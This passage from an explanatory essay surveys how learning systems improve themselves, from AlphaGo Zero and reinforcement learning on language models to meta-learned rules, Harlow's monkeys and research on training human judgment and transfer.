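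The researchers used Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Before each move, their search program simulated 10,000 continuations, exploring the promising ones further, and then played the move it had explored most. The researchers first trained a network to imitate this program. Without looking ahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against it.

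Letting the network guide the search helped much more. The guided search won 97 per cent of its games against the original. The network cut the search's speed by about half, but the guidance more than made up for this, since doubling the number of simulations in the original search produced a win rate of only 56 per cent.

The network's strength also depended on what it learned to imitate. One network learned to predict the search's final move, and another learned what share of the simulations each move had received. Both predicted the final move about equally well, but the second played better, by about 50 Elo points. The shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so the network can concentrate on positions where a mistake would matter.

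Later networks playing without search comfortably beat earlier networks playing with it. The final program, with search, won 75 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. It still won 59 per cent when MoHex used ten times as many. Anthony and colleagues could not test it against newer versions of MoHex, which were considerably stronger.

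### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues independently developed the same method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, using far more computation. DeepMind (2017) called their program, AlphaGo Zero, "arguably the strongest Go player in history". It started from random play and used no human games.

Its network takes the current board and recent positions as input. It outputs a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of who will win, between −1 and 1. The search runs 1,600 simulations per move. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

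*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *cP*(*s*, *a*)√(Σ*N*)/(1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

where *Q* is the average forecast after that move so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is how often the search has tried it, Σ*N* is the total for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. Suppose the total is 100. An untried move with a probability of 0.3 then gets a bonus of 3*c*, but a move with the same probability and 29 tries gets only 0.1*c*. The search therefore begins with moves the network rates highly and increasingly relies on what it finds.

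When a game ends, every position in it becomes a training example with two targets: the share of simulations each move received, π, and the winner, *z*. (Here π is a set of search results, not a policy as in the theorem.) Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σπ(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the winner. The second moves the network's probability for each move towards the share of simulations that move received in the search. If a move had a probability of 0.4 but received 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations, training pushes that probability towards 0.75. The last term discourages large weights.

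Without the theorem's guarantee, the researchers let a new network generate training games only after it had won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best network so far. A network of equal strength would pass this test by luck about 2 per cent of the time, so a bad replacement was unlikely but not impossible.

The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when it played the network's highest-probability move without searching. The lower rating was close to the 3,144 of the complete program that had beaten the European champion in 2015 using search. Training had made much of the earlier program's foresight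 unnecessary, but search still added 2,130 points to the new program's rating.

AlphaGo Zero also came to choose some corner sequences that human players had not known. A network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse. So the loop did more than rediscover what people already knew about Go.

### What stayed fixed, and why the gains slowed

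The rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect model of how each move would change the board, so it never faced a problem like the movers' forgotten radiator. The search algorithm and the learning rule stayed the same throughout each run. Before each run, the researchers used a separate program to tune the search settings, with a network from an earlier run. This was a small improvement to the improver, but the training loop didn't produce it.

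The first run started from random moves and took 36 hours to surpass the version that defeated Lee Sedol, which was rated 3,739. The second took about 40 days to reach a rating roughly 1,450 points above that. The runs used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the improvement came early.

Anthony and colleagues' analysis helps explain why such gains slow down. In each round, the network can learn only from the search's improvements on its own choices, and it may not learn all of them. If the network already chose the same moves as the search, it would have nothing left to learn. AlphaGo Zero was far from that point, since its search was still much stronger than its network. Its gains more likely slowed because the network had trouble reproducing, without searching, what the search found over many simulations. Its developers also reduced the size of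 the learning steps during training, which would slow later changes.

Go also has a best possible strategy, so even a perfect loop would eventually stop improving. But progress needn't slow early. Anthony and colleagues' Hex program showed no sign of having levelled off when they stopped training it.

### Checking an answer and producing one

A language model can run a similar loop by sampling many solutions to a problem instead of searching through moves, then checking the solutions and training on the results. The checker might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or run tests on a program. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

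One common training method scores each solution in a group by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one solution in eight is correct, it scores about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, none scores higher than the others and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would therefore learn nothing from more than 99.9 per cent of groups of eight.

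When there is no answer key, the model has to check itself. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compares a model's accuracy on a single attempt, Acc_gen, with the accuracy of the answer that a checker selects from *n* attempts, Acc_ver. There is a positive generation-verification gap when

Acc_ver(*n*) > Acc_gen

The checker can be as simple as a majority vote. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time and makes three independent attempts. The majority answer will be right 64.8 per cent of the time, so training on it could help. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority answer will be right 35.2 per cent of the time, and training on it will do harm.

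If training made the model match the vote exactly each time, its accuracy on the first question would rise over repeated rounds from 60 per cent to 65, then 72, and eventually 100, while its accuracy on the second would fall from 40 to 35, then 28, and eventually zero. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy would stay at 50 per cent, but the model would have become certain of whichever answer it originally favoured. Real training may do better, because learning one problem can help with others, but the checker still has to supply information the model doesn't already use when it answers.

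*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* found that majority voting was more accurate than single attempts on average in three of its test datasets. *Mind the Gap* (2024) notes that the model's attempts have to vary, because a checker can't improve on a model that always gives the same answer. An outside checker avoids the problem with voting, but somebody has to provide the answer key or the tests.

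### New abilities or better use of old ones

Even with a reliable checker, training might only make a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

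In their main comparisons, training improved results on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook the trained ones when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This table shows one model at successive stages of training, with all results in per cent:

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
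| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The three blocks of 150 training steps raised the share of new problems the model solved in one attempt by 14.9, 2.0 and 1.2 percentage points. The share it could solve within 256 attempts fell.

Of 30 competition problems, an original model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. The researchers read the solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems that an original model had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24. But training didn't always narrow the range of problems a model could solve. After 150 steps, models trained with three of the six algorithms the researchers compared did slightly better than the original model on new problems with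 256 attempts.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to better answer formatting, but finds that longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

Other researchers think training can create new abilities by combining old ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied models trained to combine given numbers to reach a target. The models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and used arrangements of operations that were new to them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on steps it can already manage can lead it to produce complex solutions it never produced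 before.

Arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 90 per cent, it will succeed about 12 per cent of the time. Training only made each step more reliable, but a solution that was practically unreachable became fairly common, so the two sides may sometimes be describing the same change.

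The evidence that models learn to combine skills is mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models often scored above 69 per cent on separate mathematical skills after training, but mostly failed when a problem needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most of its tests that required a new kind of strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen worked two-part examples. A model that had only the separate skills did not improve.

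Training on combined problems seems to help. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems did better on chains of three than models trained only on single problems. The smallest model scored 69 per cent instead of 40, and the largest 78 instead of 58. These are average scores, so they don't show whether the original models could have solved the same chains with enough attempts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks carries over to the separate skills, but that practising those skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

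Help from a better model can extend the range more directly. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions did better than the original at every number of attempts they tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher to help with problems near or beyond a model's limit, then reinforced what the model had learned. Results improved whether the model had one attempt or 256. This is good evidence that training can extend a model's original range, but some of the new information came from the teacher.

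Overall, the experiments support sharpening as the main effect of short training, with some new combinations when the training problems require them. They don't establish a limit for much longer training or for larger models, since the largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models find new approaches less easily than AlphaGo Zero because there are vastly more possible sentences than Go moves. A language model needs its earlier training to suggest sensible sentences, but that training also keeps it close to what it already knows. AlphaGo Zero could try any legal move, and its developers added random noise so that it would sometimes try unlikely ones.

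### A better chooser, but is it a better improver?

AlphaGo Zero clearly became a better chooser, since its network played far better after training, even without search. The language models also became better choosers, at least when they had only one attempt. It is harder to say whether AlphaGo Zero or the language models became better improvers.

AlphaGo Zero's network guides the search that produces its training games. A new network would probably learn Go faster from a late network's games than from an early network's, mostly because it would acquire the late network's knowledge of Go. If researchers trained the late version on an unrelated game from scratch, it would use the same search algorithm and learning rule as the early version, and its knowledge of Go would probably be of little use. The training loop therefore improved the network's knowledge of Go but not its way of learning.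 The gains in Go also appear to have slowed, so there is no evidence that they compounded.

With language models, one round of training can make the next harder. If the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found continued, the model would produce fewer of the rare successes it needs to learn anything new.

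## Learning to learn

AlphaGo Zero's learning rule stayed the same as its play improved. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment in which monkeys seemed to get better at learning itself.

### Harlow's monkeys

Harlow showed each monkey two objects, one with food under it, and let the monkey move one aside. The food stayed under the same object for several trials, whether that object was on the left or the right, and then Harlow brought out a new pair. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that the monkeys worked through 344 such problems.

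On the first trial with a new pair of objects, a monkey can only guess. The result shows which object is right, so a perfect learner would make no mistakes from the second trial on. The monkeys were right on the second trial 52 per cent of the time in the first 8 problems and more than 90 per cent of the time in the last 112.

The monkeys improved by getting more out of a single trial. Knowing more about particular objects can't explain the improvement, because every pair was new and the features that went with food in one problem might not in the next. The first trial shows which of the two objects is right, which is one bit of information. A monkey that is right 52 per cent of the time on the second trial uses about a thousandth of that bit, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time uses a little over half. This comparison is close to a swap test, because monkeys early and late in training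 both start a problem knowing nothing about the objects and get one trial.

One could fairly say that the monkeys had just learned one more fact, that staying with an object that had food and leaving one that didn't gets them more food. There is no sharp line between knowledge and a better way of learning, but this fact is about how to use evidence, so it helps with objects the monkeys have never seen. Medin preferred an even simpler account, in which monkeys generalise from one problem to the next using feedback from the rewards they expect, without forming an abstract strategy.

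The variety of problems mattered. In a 1968 experiment, monkeys given ten new problems each day were later better at learning about new objects than monkeys given seven familiar problems and three new ones. But monkeys that had practised every pairing of just four objects, with the right answer changing repeatedly, also did very well with new objects straight away.

### The two loops

Researchers call this meta-learning and describe it with two loops. An inner loop learns one task, and an outer loop adjusts how the inner loop learns. If *x* is again what the learner has retained and φ is its way of learning, the outer loop looks for the φ that maximises

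*J*(φ) = E[*R*ₑ(*x*ₙ)]

Here *e* is one of the tasks the learner meets, *n* is the number of updates it gets, and *R*ₑ(*x*ₙ) is how well it does on that task after those updates. E is the average over tasks and chance. In Harlow's experiment, *e* is a pair of objects, *n* is 1, and *R*ₑ is 1 if the monkey is right on the second trial and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a learner always picks the object it likes better, and starts with a liking of 0.5 for one and 0.2 for the other. After each trial, it moves its liking for the chosen object a fraction φ of the way towards the result, which is 1 for food and 0 for nothing. With φ at 0.1, an empty result lowers 0.5 only to 0.45, and the learner needs nine empty results before it switches. It will be right on the second trial only in the half of problems where it started out preferring the right object. With φ at 0.7, one empty result lowers the liking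 to 0.15, so the learner switches and is always right on the second trial. An outer loop that tried both values would keep 0.7. But if the right object had food under it only some of the time, a φ of 0.7 would make the learner overreact to bad luck.

Evolution can act as an outer loop, but something must also have adjusted the monkeys' learning within their lifetimes. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) proposes that both loops run in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain. In the slow loop, dopamine, which neurons release in response to unexpected rewards, adjusts the connections there over many problems. The fast loop needs no change in the connections. The network feeds its activity back into itself, so a trace of "that object had food" can survive until the next trial and affect the choice. The connections correspond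 to φ and the activity to *x*.

The researchers trained an artificial network of this kind and, according to DeepMind, used it to recreate six neuroscience experiments, including Harlow's. This shows that the mechanism could work, but as NeuWrite West's *How the brain learns to learn* points out, it doesn't show that brains use it. To test whether they do, the article suggests disrupting dopamine inputs to the prefrontal cortex and seeing whether animals stop improving from one of Harlow's problems to the next.

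### A learning rule that people didn't write

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, or agent, learns from rewards. People have usually written its learning rules by hand. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used an outer loop to find one, called DiscoRL. The rule is itself a neural network, which they call the meta-network, and they trained it like this:

1. Start many agents, each in its own environment. The shared meta-network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and sets targets for what the agent should do and predict.
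2. Let the agents learn from those targets. At first the meta-network is random, so its targets are useless.
3. Measure how well the agents perform, and calculate which small changes to the meta-network would have made them perform better.
4. Make those changes and continue, replacing old agents with beginners from time to time.

The agents also make some predictions that have no meaning at the start, so the outer loop can develop a use for them. In the finished rule, these predictions carried information about upcoming events, such as large rewards.

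In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) trained an earlier learning rule only on toy environments, and agents using it still learned Atari games reasonably well, which showed that such rules can carry over to new problems. For DiscoRL, the researchers first trained a rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or roughly matched the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and that it improved with more, and more varied, training environments.

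Independent tests in 2026 gave mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, a well-known rule designed by people, on six games. Disco103 won on two, including Qbert, where it averaged 874 against DQN's 409. DQN won on the other four, including LunarLander, by 188 to 94. The test was small-scale, with simple networks and four million steps to learn each game, while DiscoRL's developers had used larger networks and far more experience. A learned rule may therefore suit some conditions better than others, but these results don't overturn the original one.

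Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on teams, although it had been discovered with agents that learned alone. In one short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 after training. But when the trained agent was paired with the untrained version of its partner, the agent did slightly worse than before training, so the apparent progress depended on the partner. In a cooperative cooking game, agents using Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 3.0 for agents using a standard human-designed method.

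Another approach is to have a language model rewrite the code of existing learning rules and keep the versions that train better agents. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did this for three families of rules and improved average scores in all 26 combinations of rule and task, with median gains of 40, 84 and 32 per cent. These gains were over the researchers' own standard versions of the rules. When the search started from stronger open-source code on nine of the tasks, the median gain was only 2.6 per cent, which suggests that human designers had already found much of the improvement this search could find.

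### Why no way of learning is best for everything

Part of the trouble in moving to new conditions is unavoidable. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if a search method does better than another on some class of problems, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

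where each sum runs over every possible problem *f*. A problem is an assignment of scores to options, *m* is the number of different options the method has tried, and *d* is the list of scores it has seen.

Suppose movers can turn a sofa three ways, and it either fits or jams each way. That makes eight possible combinations of results. The first attempt succeeds in four of the eight, whichever way the movers try. If it jams, trying either of the other two ways succeeds in two of the remaining four. Across all eight combinations, no order is better than any other, and using the first result to choose the second attempt doesn't help.

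Now suppose A and B present the same depth to the door, so that they either both fit or both jam. Only four combinations remain. Trying A and then B succeeds in two of them, while trying A and then C succeeds in three. The second method is better because it uses something the remaining problems have in common, which is that B jams whenever A does.

The theorem applies to outer loops too. People often choose between learning methods by keeping the one that does best on cases it wasn't trained on. Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos* describes a later paper by Wolpert, in which keeping the method that does *worst* on such cases works just as well if all problems are equally likely.

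The problems a learner meets in practice have more pattern than most possible problems. With 100 options that each either work or don't, there are about 10³⁰ possible problems. Listing the answers to one takes 100 bits, and fewer than one in a thousand of the problems have enough pattern to be described in fewer than 90. An average over all possible problems therefore mostly covers problems where nothing can be learned. In our world, objects keep their shape and food tends to stay where it is, so a learner can gain a great deal by relying on such regularities and lose only on problems it will hardly ever face.

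It can still lose when a familiar regularity breaks. Some experimenters brought an old pair of objects back later the same day with the food under the other one. Monkeys with long practice at Harlow's kind of problem were right on the first trial only 17 per cent of the time, much worse than guessing. (This also shows that they remembered individual problems, which Harlow had doubted.)

The structure that problems share also limits how much learning can improve. Harlow's monkeys were already right more than 90 per cent of the time on the second trial, so they could improve by less than 10 percentage points. After that, further gains would have to come from a wider range of problems with more shared structure to find.

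### Adding a third loop

If an outer loop can improve an inner one, a third loop could improve the outer one. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement. In the inner loop, an algorithm trains a model, such as an image classifier. In the second loop, a language-model agent writes and tests better training algorithms. The third loop adjusts the agent to make it better at finding algorithms. The adjusted agent is a better improver in the sense of the first section if its gains carry over to new tasks.

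Each loop needs far more computation than the one below it. The inner loop can learn from a single trial, but the second must complete a whole course of training to get one result, and the third must complete a search for a training method. Li and colleagues estimate that fully testing 230 candidate rules would take about 1,330 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). They cut this to 87 hours by giving most candidates only a short test. A third loop that compared 100 ways of searching, with one 87-hour search each, would still need 8,700 hours.

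One search each might not be enough because the results are noisy. On one robot task, the same rule scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

Suitable tasks are also scarce. Goldie and colleagues list five existing collections that hold only 7 to 75 tasks each because people have to build every task by hand. Their own program, DiscoGen, generates tasks by varying the datasets and the parts of the algorithm that the agent may change. It can produce about 99 billion tasks, but 98 per cent of them are in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Many also differ only in which datasets they use, so the number of substantially different tasks must be far smaller.

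Gaspard tried to overcome the scarcity of games by making them from random neural networks, which determine how the game responds to each action and what it rewards. A learning rule that he trained on sixteen such games beat its untrained version on all 26 games he tested. On four games of the same kind that were not used in training, it closed 96 per cent of the gap between random play and DQN. On each of the six games designed by people, its average score was below DQN's. Random games are easy to make, but they may have too little in common with the games people care about. The rule also had far less training than DiscoRL, so more training might help.

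Goldie and colleagues also tested a third loop, in which one language model rewrote an agent's instructions 30 times, based on how well the agent's algorithms did on datasets it hadn't seen. In one version all 30 rewrites used the same task, and in another each used a different task. On new tasks from familiar areas, the agent tuned on varied tasks was rated 102 Elo points higher, enough to win about 64 per cent of comparisons. In areas left out of the tuning, its lead was 41 points, with overlapping margins of error. As with Harlow's monkeys, variety seems to have helped. Before this tuning, the agents they tested did worse overall than standard human-written algorithms, though the agents used open models from 2025, which are weaker than today's best.

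This is modest evidence that a third loop can produce a better improver. It isn't evidence that improvements compound, because the model that rewrote the instructions stayed the same. A fourth loop could improve how that model rewrites, but then the fourth loop would be fixed, much as deciding how to decide leaves a further decision.

Goldie and colleagues cite 1987 work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for the third loop. Schmidhuber also proposed a way to avoid stacking loops. In his self-referential designs, the part of the program that makes changes can also change itself. In the first section's notation, the operation *R* that revises the improver φ becomes part of φ. Designers then don't have to decide how many levels to build, and an improvement in how the program makes changes can help it make the next one.

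The program still needs evidence about which changes help, and that evidence is as hard to get as before. A change to how it learns may improve results only many tasks later, by which time the program will have made other changes that could equally explain the gain. A bad change could also damage the program's ability to notice or undo it, whereas a fixed outer loop can discard a bad inner loop. Schmidhuber's later design, the Gödel machine, addresses this danger by requiring the program to prove that a change is worthwhile before making it.

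## How far people can improve their own judgment

People are the one natural case of minds that deliberately try to improve how they think. They have been doing so for thousands of years, while programs that revise their own way of learning are recent. Psychologists have tested some of people's methods and found that even an hour of training can measurably improve the kind of judgment practised, though improving thinking in general is much harder.

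### Forty-five minutes of training

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament between five university teams. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments during the tournament, reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 of them to different kinds of training, and had them work alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in teams. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

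The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Someone who says 90 per cent scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if the event happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. These are the average scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

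| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Over the tournament's four years, training improved the scores of people who worked alone by 6 to 12 per cent. Working in a team usually helped more. Neither helped much with real surprises. In December 2011 a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, after forecasters had spent months sensibly lowering the probability of a deadly clash in those waters. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, slightly worse than untrained people working alone.

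The elite teams consisted of the 60 best forecasters from the first year. If luck had put them at the top, their performance should have slipped back towards the average, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports two consecutive years in which it didn't. The 2014 paper concludes that skill grew faster when top performers worked together. That may be true, but the researchers had chosen these forecasters for their ability, and the elite teams also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. The experiment can't separate the effects of talent and effort from the benefit of working with other top forecasters.

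### Knowing about a bias and avoiding it

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments on reducing six common biases, including confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. The experiments had 243 and 238 participants, who either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The video explained three of the biases and how to counter them. Players of the game made decisions in situations such as a search for a missing neighbour, then saw how biased those decisions had been and got more practice.

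The game reduced bias by 46 per cent in the first experiment and 32 per cent in the second. Two or three months later, the reductions were still 35 and 24 per cent. The video's immediate effects were smaller, at 19 and 26 per cent, but they lasted about as well. Players also improved on three forms of confirmation bias that the game hadn't covered.

In the first experiment, people who had just watched the video were better at recognising biases and telling them apart than those who had played the game, but showed more bias themselves. Ryle described a somewhat similar case, a chess player who can recite every maxim but plays badly.

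The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from having taken a similar test before. About a fifth of the participants also missed the final test. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found more reassuring evidence in a field experiment. They gave business students a game of this kind either before or after an unannounced case exercise in one of their courses, and the students who had already played were more likely to choose the best solution. As the science news site PsyPost notes, this is a single experiment and needs repeating in other fields.

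### A tutor that corrects how people plan

A forecaster can learn from results, but results can mislead, because a bad decision sometimes turns out well. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, built a tutor that corrects how people reach a decision. They used the game in which a spider crosses a web and players click to reveal the points at each stop. This time the first stop was worth at most 4 points, the second 8 and the third 48, and each click took away 1 point. The best strategy is to click on the far ends first and stop clicking as soon as one shows 48.

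A computer calculated *Q*(*b*, *c*), the long-run value of making click *c* with beliefs *b*. The tutor then scored each click by how far it fell short of the best one available:

loss(*b*, *c*) = max *Q*(*b*, *c*′) − *Q*(*b*, *c*)

The larger the loss, the longer the player had to wait, while the tutor highlighted a better click. Other groups practised without feedback, or heard only whether their first move was right. Everyone then took a test without help. In these results, 0 is the score for moving at random and 100 is roughly the best possible:

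| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves | Practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer flight-planning game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight planning, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Near transfer is psychologists' term for improvement on tasks much like the practised one, such as the flight-planning game. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that seem quite different, even though the same skill would help. In the road-trip task, people looked up hotel prices to find a cheap route to any city with an airport. Prices varied most in the airport cities, so it was again best to check the ends of the routes first.

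The tutor's lead over practice alone fell from about 17 points to 8, and its lead over feedback on moves could have been chance. Nearly everyone who had the tutor learned to start from the ends of the web, but they checked an airport hotel first in only 46 per cent of the road trips. Even that figure probably overstates how well the lesson transfers, because they planned the trips straight after training and the researchers had asked them how the lesson might apply to a road trip. Callaway and colleagues expect less transfer in everyday life.

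In a further experiment, people kept using the tutor's strategy where it had no particular advantage. They had learned a good planning strategy but not how to tell when it was useful. The computer, rather than the learners, had also found the strategy. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) extends the approach to problems where people can observe only part of the situation, but a program still discovers what people should learn.

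### Why practice seldom makes people smarter in general

In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised repeating back strings of digits. After about 230 hours he could repeat 79 digits instead of 7. He was a keen runner, and he remembered many of the digits by treating them as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six, because his strategy worked only for digits.

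Companies sell brain training as a way of improving thinking in general. Adrian Owen and colleagues tested this in 2010 on 11,430 people, who practised online for six weeks. The participants got better at every task they practised, but the researchers found no evidence that these gains transferred to other tasks, even closely related ones.

Other researchers hoped that training working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, would raise intelligence. In a typical exercise, people are shown a stream of letters and respond whenever a letter matches the one three places back. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on this training in 2016. People improved on similar memory tasks, but there was no convincing gain in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some kind of training. The comparison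 group needs training too because people may try harder on a test if they think they have had useful training.

Schooling seems to raise intelligence scores, but a simple correlation doesn't show this because people with higher scores also stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence*, therefore combined 142 results from three kinds of study. Some adjusted for people's earlier test scores, some used changes in the school-leaving age, and others compared children born just before and just after the cut-off for starting school. An extra year of school added 1 to 5 IQ points, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *One Year of School Comes With an IQ Bump, Meta-Analysis Shows*.

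This isn't necessarily an exception to the difficulty of far transfer. A school year provides far more practice than a few weeks of brain training, and intelligence tests draw on vocabulary, arithmetic and other things that schools teach. In a 2015 study of about 1,100 Scots tested at ages 11 and 70, Ritchie and two colleagues found that education seemed to have improved specific skills rather than a general ability behind all of them. But the skills that schools teach, such as reading, are useful almost everywhere.

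### Improvement outside the skull

Schools mostly teach methods that other people invented. Someone multiplying 47 by 29 mentally has to remember that 47 × 20 is 940 while working out 47 × 9. On paper, they can write the 940 down. The decimal system also breaks the problem into products of single digits, which a child can memorise. Multiplying with Roman numerals would be far more awkward. Dennett's Gregorian creatures gain their advantage from borrowed tools like these.

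The scientific method helps people choose between ways of thinking. In the planning experiment, people who only practised averaged 77 points. Without that group for comparison, the tutor would have seemed responsible for its pupils' whole score of 94. People also invented random assignment and the Brier score, which make it easier to find out which kinds of training work, and in this sense they have improved how they improve their judgment.

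Such methods accumulate because each generation can start from what the last one knew. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of this in 2004. Every learner copies the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, by an amount that depends on β, and a few turn out better than the original. With *N* learners, average skill changes each generation by

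Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

If α is 7 and β is 1, a group of 100 loses about 1.8 points of skill per generation, a group of 1,000 gains 0.5 and a group of 10,000 gains 2.8. The larger groups do better because they have more chances of a lucky improvement, which everyone then copies, and not because anyone in them has a better brain.

The model assumes that learners can recognise the best person to learn from and have access to them. Henrich used it to explain why people in Tasmania apparently lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Some archaeologists dispute both that history and the claim that population size explains how complex a people's tools become.

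### How much of the work the brain does

Yudkowsky's view that writing and science barely changed the brain matters here because he thinks human problem-solving depends mostly on the brain. He accepts that learning changes a brain's connections but denies that it changes how the brain makes them. In long multiplication, a page can store the 940, but a brain has to understand the problem, recall the method and notice if the answer looks wrong. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn long multiplication, even though they are surrounded by human tools.

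Henrich and others think that most of what people can do comes from accumulated culture. One of Henrich's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Three of the explorers ate flour made from nardoo, a local fern, but apparently didn't prepare it the way the Yandruwandha people did to make it safe. The men were capable, but they couldn't work out in a few weeks what the Yandruwandha had learned from their parents. They grew weaker, and Burke and Wills died in a place where the Yandruwandha lived well.

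Henrich also cites a 2007 experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from a demonstration. This suggests that the human brain's main advantage, at least early in life, is in acquiring culture. The result also fits Yudkowsky's view that the advantage depends on a difference between brains.

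Those who emphasize culture and those who emphasize brains are partly answering different questions. Brains have changed little in the last 10,000 years, so culture must explain most of the growth in human abilities over that period. But when a child and a chimpanzee grow up in the same home, most of the difference between them must come from their brains. If ability is something like the product of brains and culture, doubling either one doubles ability, and no definite share of it can be attributed to each.

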